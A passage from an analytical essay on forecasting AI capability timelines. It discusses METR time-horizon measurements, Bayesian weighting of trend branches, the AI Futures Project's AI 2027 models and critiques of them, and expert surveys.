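New measurements of the horizon would change these weights slowly. METR's interval for Mythos spans a factor of 6.5, so an estimate of growth between two such measurements has a standard error of about one doubling. After six months, growth would be 2.8-fold, 1.4-fold and 8-fold in the three branches. If METR measured sixfold growth, Bayes' theorem would raise the weight of the acceleration branch only from 10% to 18%, because an error of one doubling could easily turn 2.8-fold growth into sixfold. If that pace continued and METR measured 36-fold growth after a year, halfway through the two-year forecast, the weight would still be only about 52%.

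It is therefore better to monitor the mechanism as well as its result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted, proposes specific triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks by themselves or substantially automating more than half of AI research. It also recommends monitoring that can detect discontinuities, and treats how much AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator.

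A trigger needs an agreed measurement, or people will dispute whether it has occurred. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold.

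The condition for failure has to be just as specific. A forecaster might promise to abandon a constant doubling time if three leading models in a row fall outside the 90% interval on the same side. This would happen by chance about once in 4,000 times if the errors were independent, but the forecaster should expect more false alarms because all the models are scored on the same tests. Intermediate predictions help when the main one is years away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned Anthropic's loosely worded forecast of "powerful AI" into a claim that events could refute, and described what progress would have to look like along the way.

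### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has come closest to carrying out these steps in public. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of the scenario's forecasting models gave about 40% weight to an exponential curve for the time horizon and about 40% to a superexponential one, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last.

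In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025) showed that the second curve reaches any required horizon within 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. titotal reports that when a reader lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave 2035 as the median date for a superhuman coder. The date depended heavily on the 10%, which the model treated as certain. With 5%, the curve reaches infinity after 90 months, and with 15%, after 30.

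Mowshowitz replied in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that mixing curves was a way to express uncertainty, and that nobody had designed the model to start from nanoseconds. He also thought nonsensical output was acceptable once a model reaches a singularity, but he agreed that the parameters should have been uncertain too. He and the critic both note that the model added feedback from AI research to every curve, including the "exponential" one. So no branch of the model simply continued the present trend, although one appeared to.

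The group has since rebuilt its model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group admits that nobody knows what time horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite one does, so it added two other ways to estimate how far away the automated coder is, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

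The simplest version of the speed-up method assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that the speed-up is now 2, that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. All three methods produced similar dates, but this is only mildly reassuring because each method sets a single input to the same larger model and leaves the rest untested.

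Each forecaster then weighted the three methods and adjusted the result. The dates are those by which they gave an automated coder a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, if companies went as fast as technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
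| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are about two years apart and the 90% dates are more than 40 years apart, so the three disagree mostly about what happens if progress slows. The forecast also assumes no pause, so an estimate of when an automated coder will actually arrive has to include the chance of one. The medians have also moved quickly. Kokotajlo's had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months before April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

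### A surprise for the model

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

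Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. The median date in these futures for a "superhuman AI researcher", which would let a company do without its human researchers, was February 2027. The dates were later when the futures also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

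It was right to shift the weights after such a surprise, but how far to shift them depends on how reliable the estimate of 1.7 is. Keeping only the futures that match 1.7 treats the estimate as certain. Suppose a forecaster gives a large speed-up a 4% chance and a small one 96%. If METR's findings are five times as likely under a large speed-up, the 4% becomes 17%. If they are twenty times as likely, it becomes 45%.

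This estimate is far from certain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure between 1.3 and 3, which by the same reasoning implies a contribution from AI of roughly 1.2 to 2.5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's cautions that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any acceleration since. METR also thinks the figure could be too low for predicting future progress if automating more research speeds it up further.

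Another problem with filtering is that a model that gave the observed outcome less than a 4% chance may have the wrong structure, and every future that survives the filter shares that structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks many people should have updated months earlier, but he writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra, who is among the most alarmed, agrees that the debate needs much more and better evidence.

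The group also scores its old predictions, which few forecasters do. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. An exchange on the blog Second Thoughts points out that, by the group's own estimate, the speed-up from AI assistance was only 17% of the predicted level, while benchmark scores and data centre construction raised the average. The speed-up is the part of the scenario that tracks the second mechanism, so it should have been scored separately. By November the same group judged the AI-driven acceleration to be five months ahead of the scenario. Either the mechanism had strengthened very quickly or at least one of the measurements was poor.

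### What expert surveys combine

A survey of experts avoids modelling. Each respondent may have considered shortages, pauses and feedback, but gives only dates or probabilities, so a reader cannot separate these scenarios. Sarma and colleagues describe a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. But the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Companies would need time to adopt the machines, but a 69-year gap is hard to explain this way. Sarma and colleagues note that wording alone can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

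When the median forecast moves by 13 years in one year, the reason is also unclear. Respondents may have seen faster progress on the present trend, or started to think an acceleration was more likely. Researchers could find out by asking respondents for separate forecasts, for instance with and without AI systems that do most AI research, and for the probability of each case.

### From a point on the line to an event in the world

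Even a perfect forecast of the line might not tell people which real-world outcomes to expect. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It, accepts that extending a steady line for a year or two often works. But it argues that nobody knows which height on the line corresponds to which outcome, just as nobody could tell how well a model would play chess from how well it predicts text.

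*AI 2027* had this problem. According to titotal, one of its forecasters assumed a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 1.5 months, and another assumed ten years. The second figure is 80 times the first, or 6.3 doublings. At one doubling every four months, two people who agreed completely on the trend line would still disagree by more than two years about when a superhuman coder would arrive.

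The forecast should include this uncertainty as a separate factor, the probability of the outcome at each height of the line. In the example with three branches, suppose the chance that AI can run a research project unaided is 5% at a horizon of 1.6 weeks, 40% at 26 weeks and 90% at 33 years. The overall chance would be 38%, with 28 percentage points coming from the present trend and 9 from the acceleration. The rare acceleration branch dominated the mean horizon, but it contributes less than a quarter of this probability, because a probability cannot exceed 100% however far the line rises. Finding out what systems with a horizon of 26 weeks can do would improve this forecast more than settling whether the acceleration branch deserves a probability of 5% or 10%.
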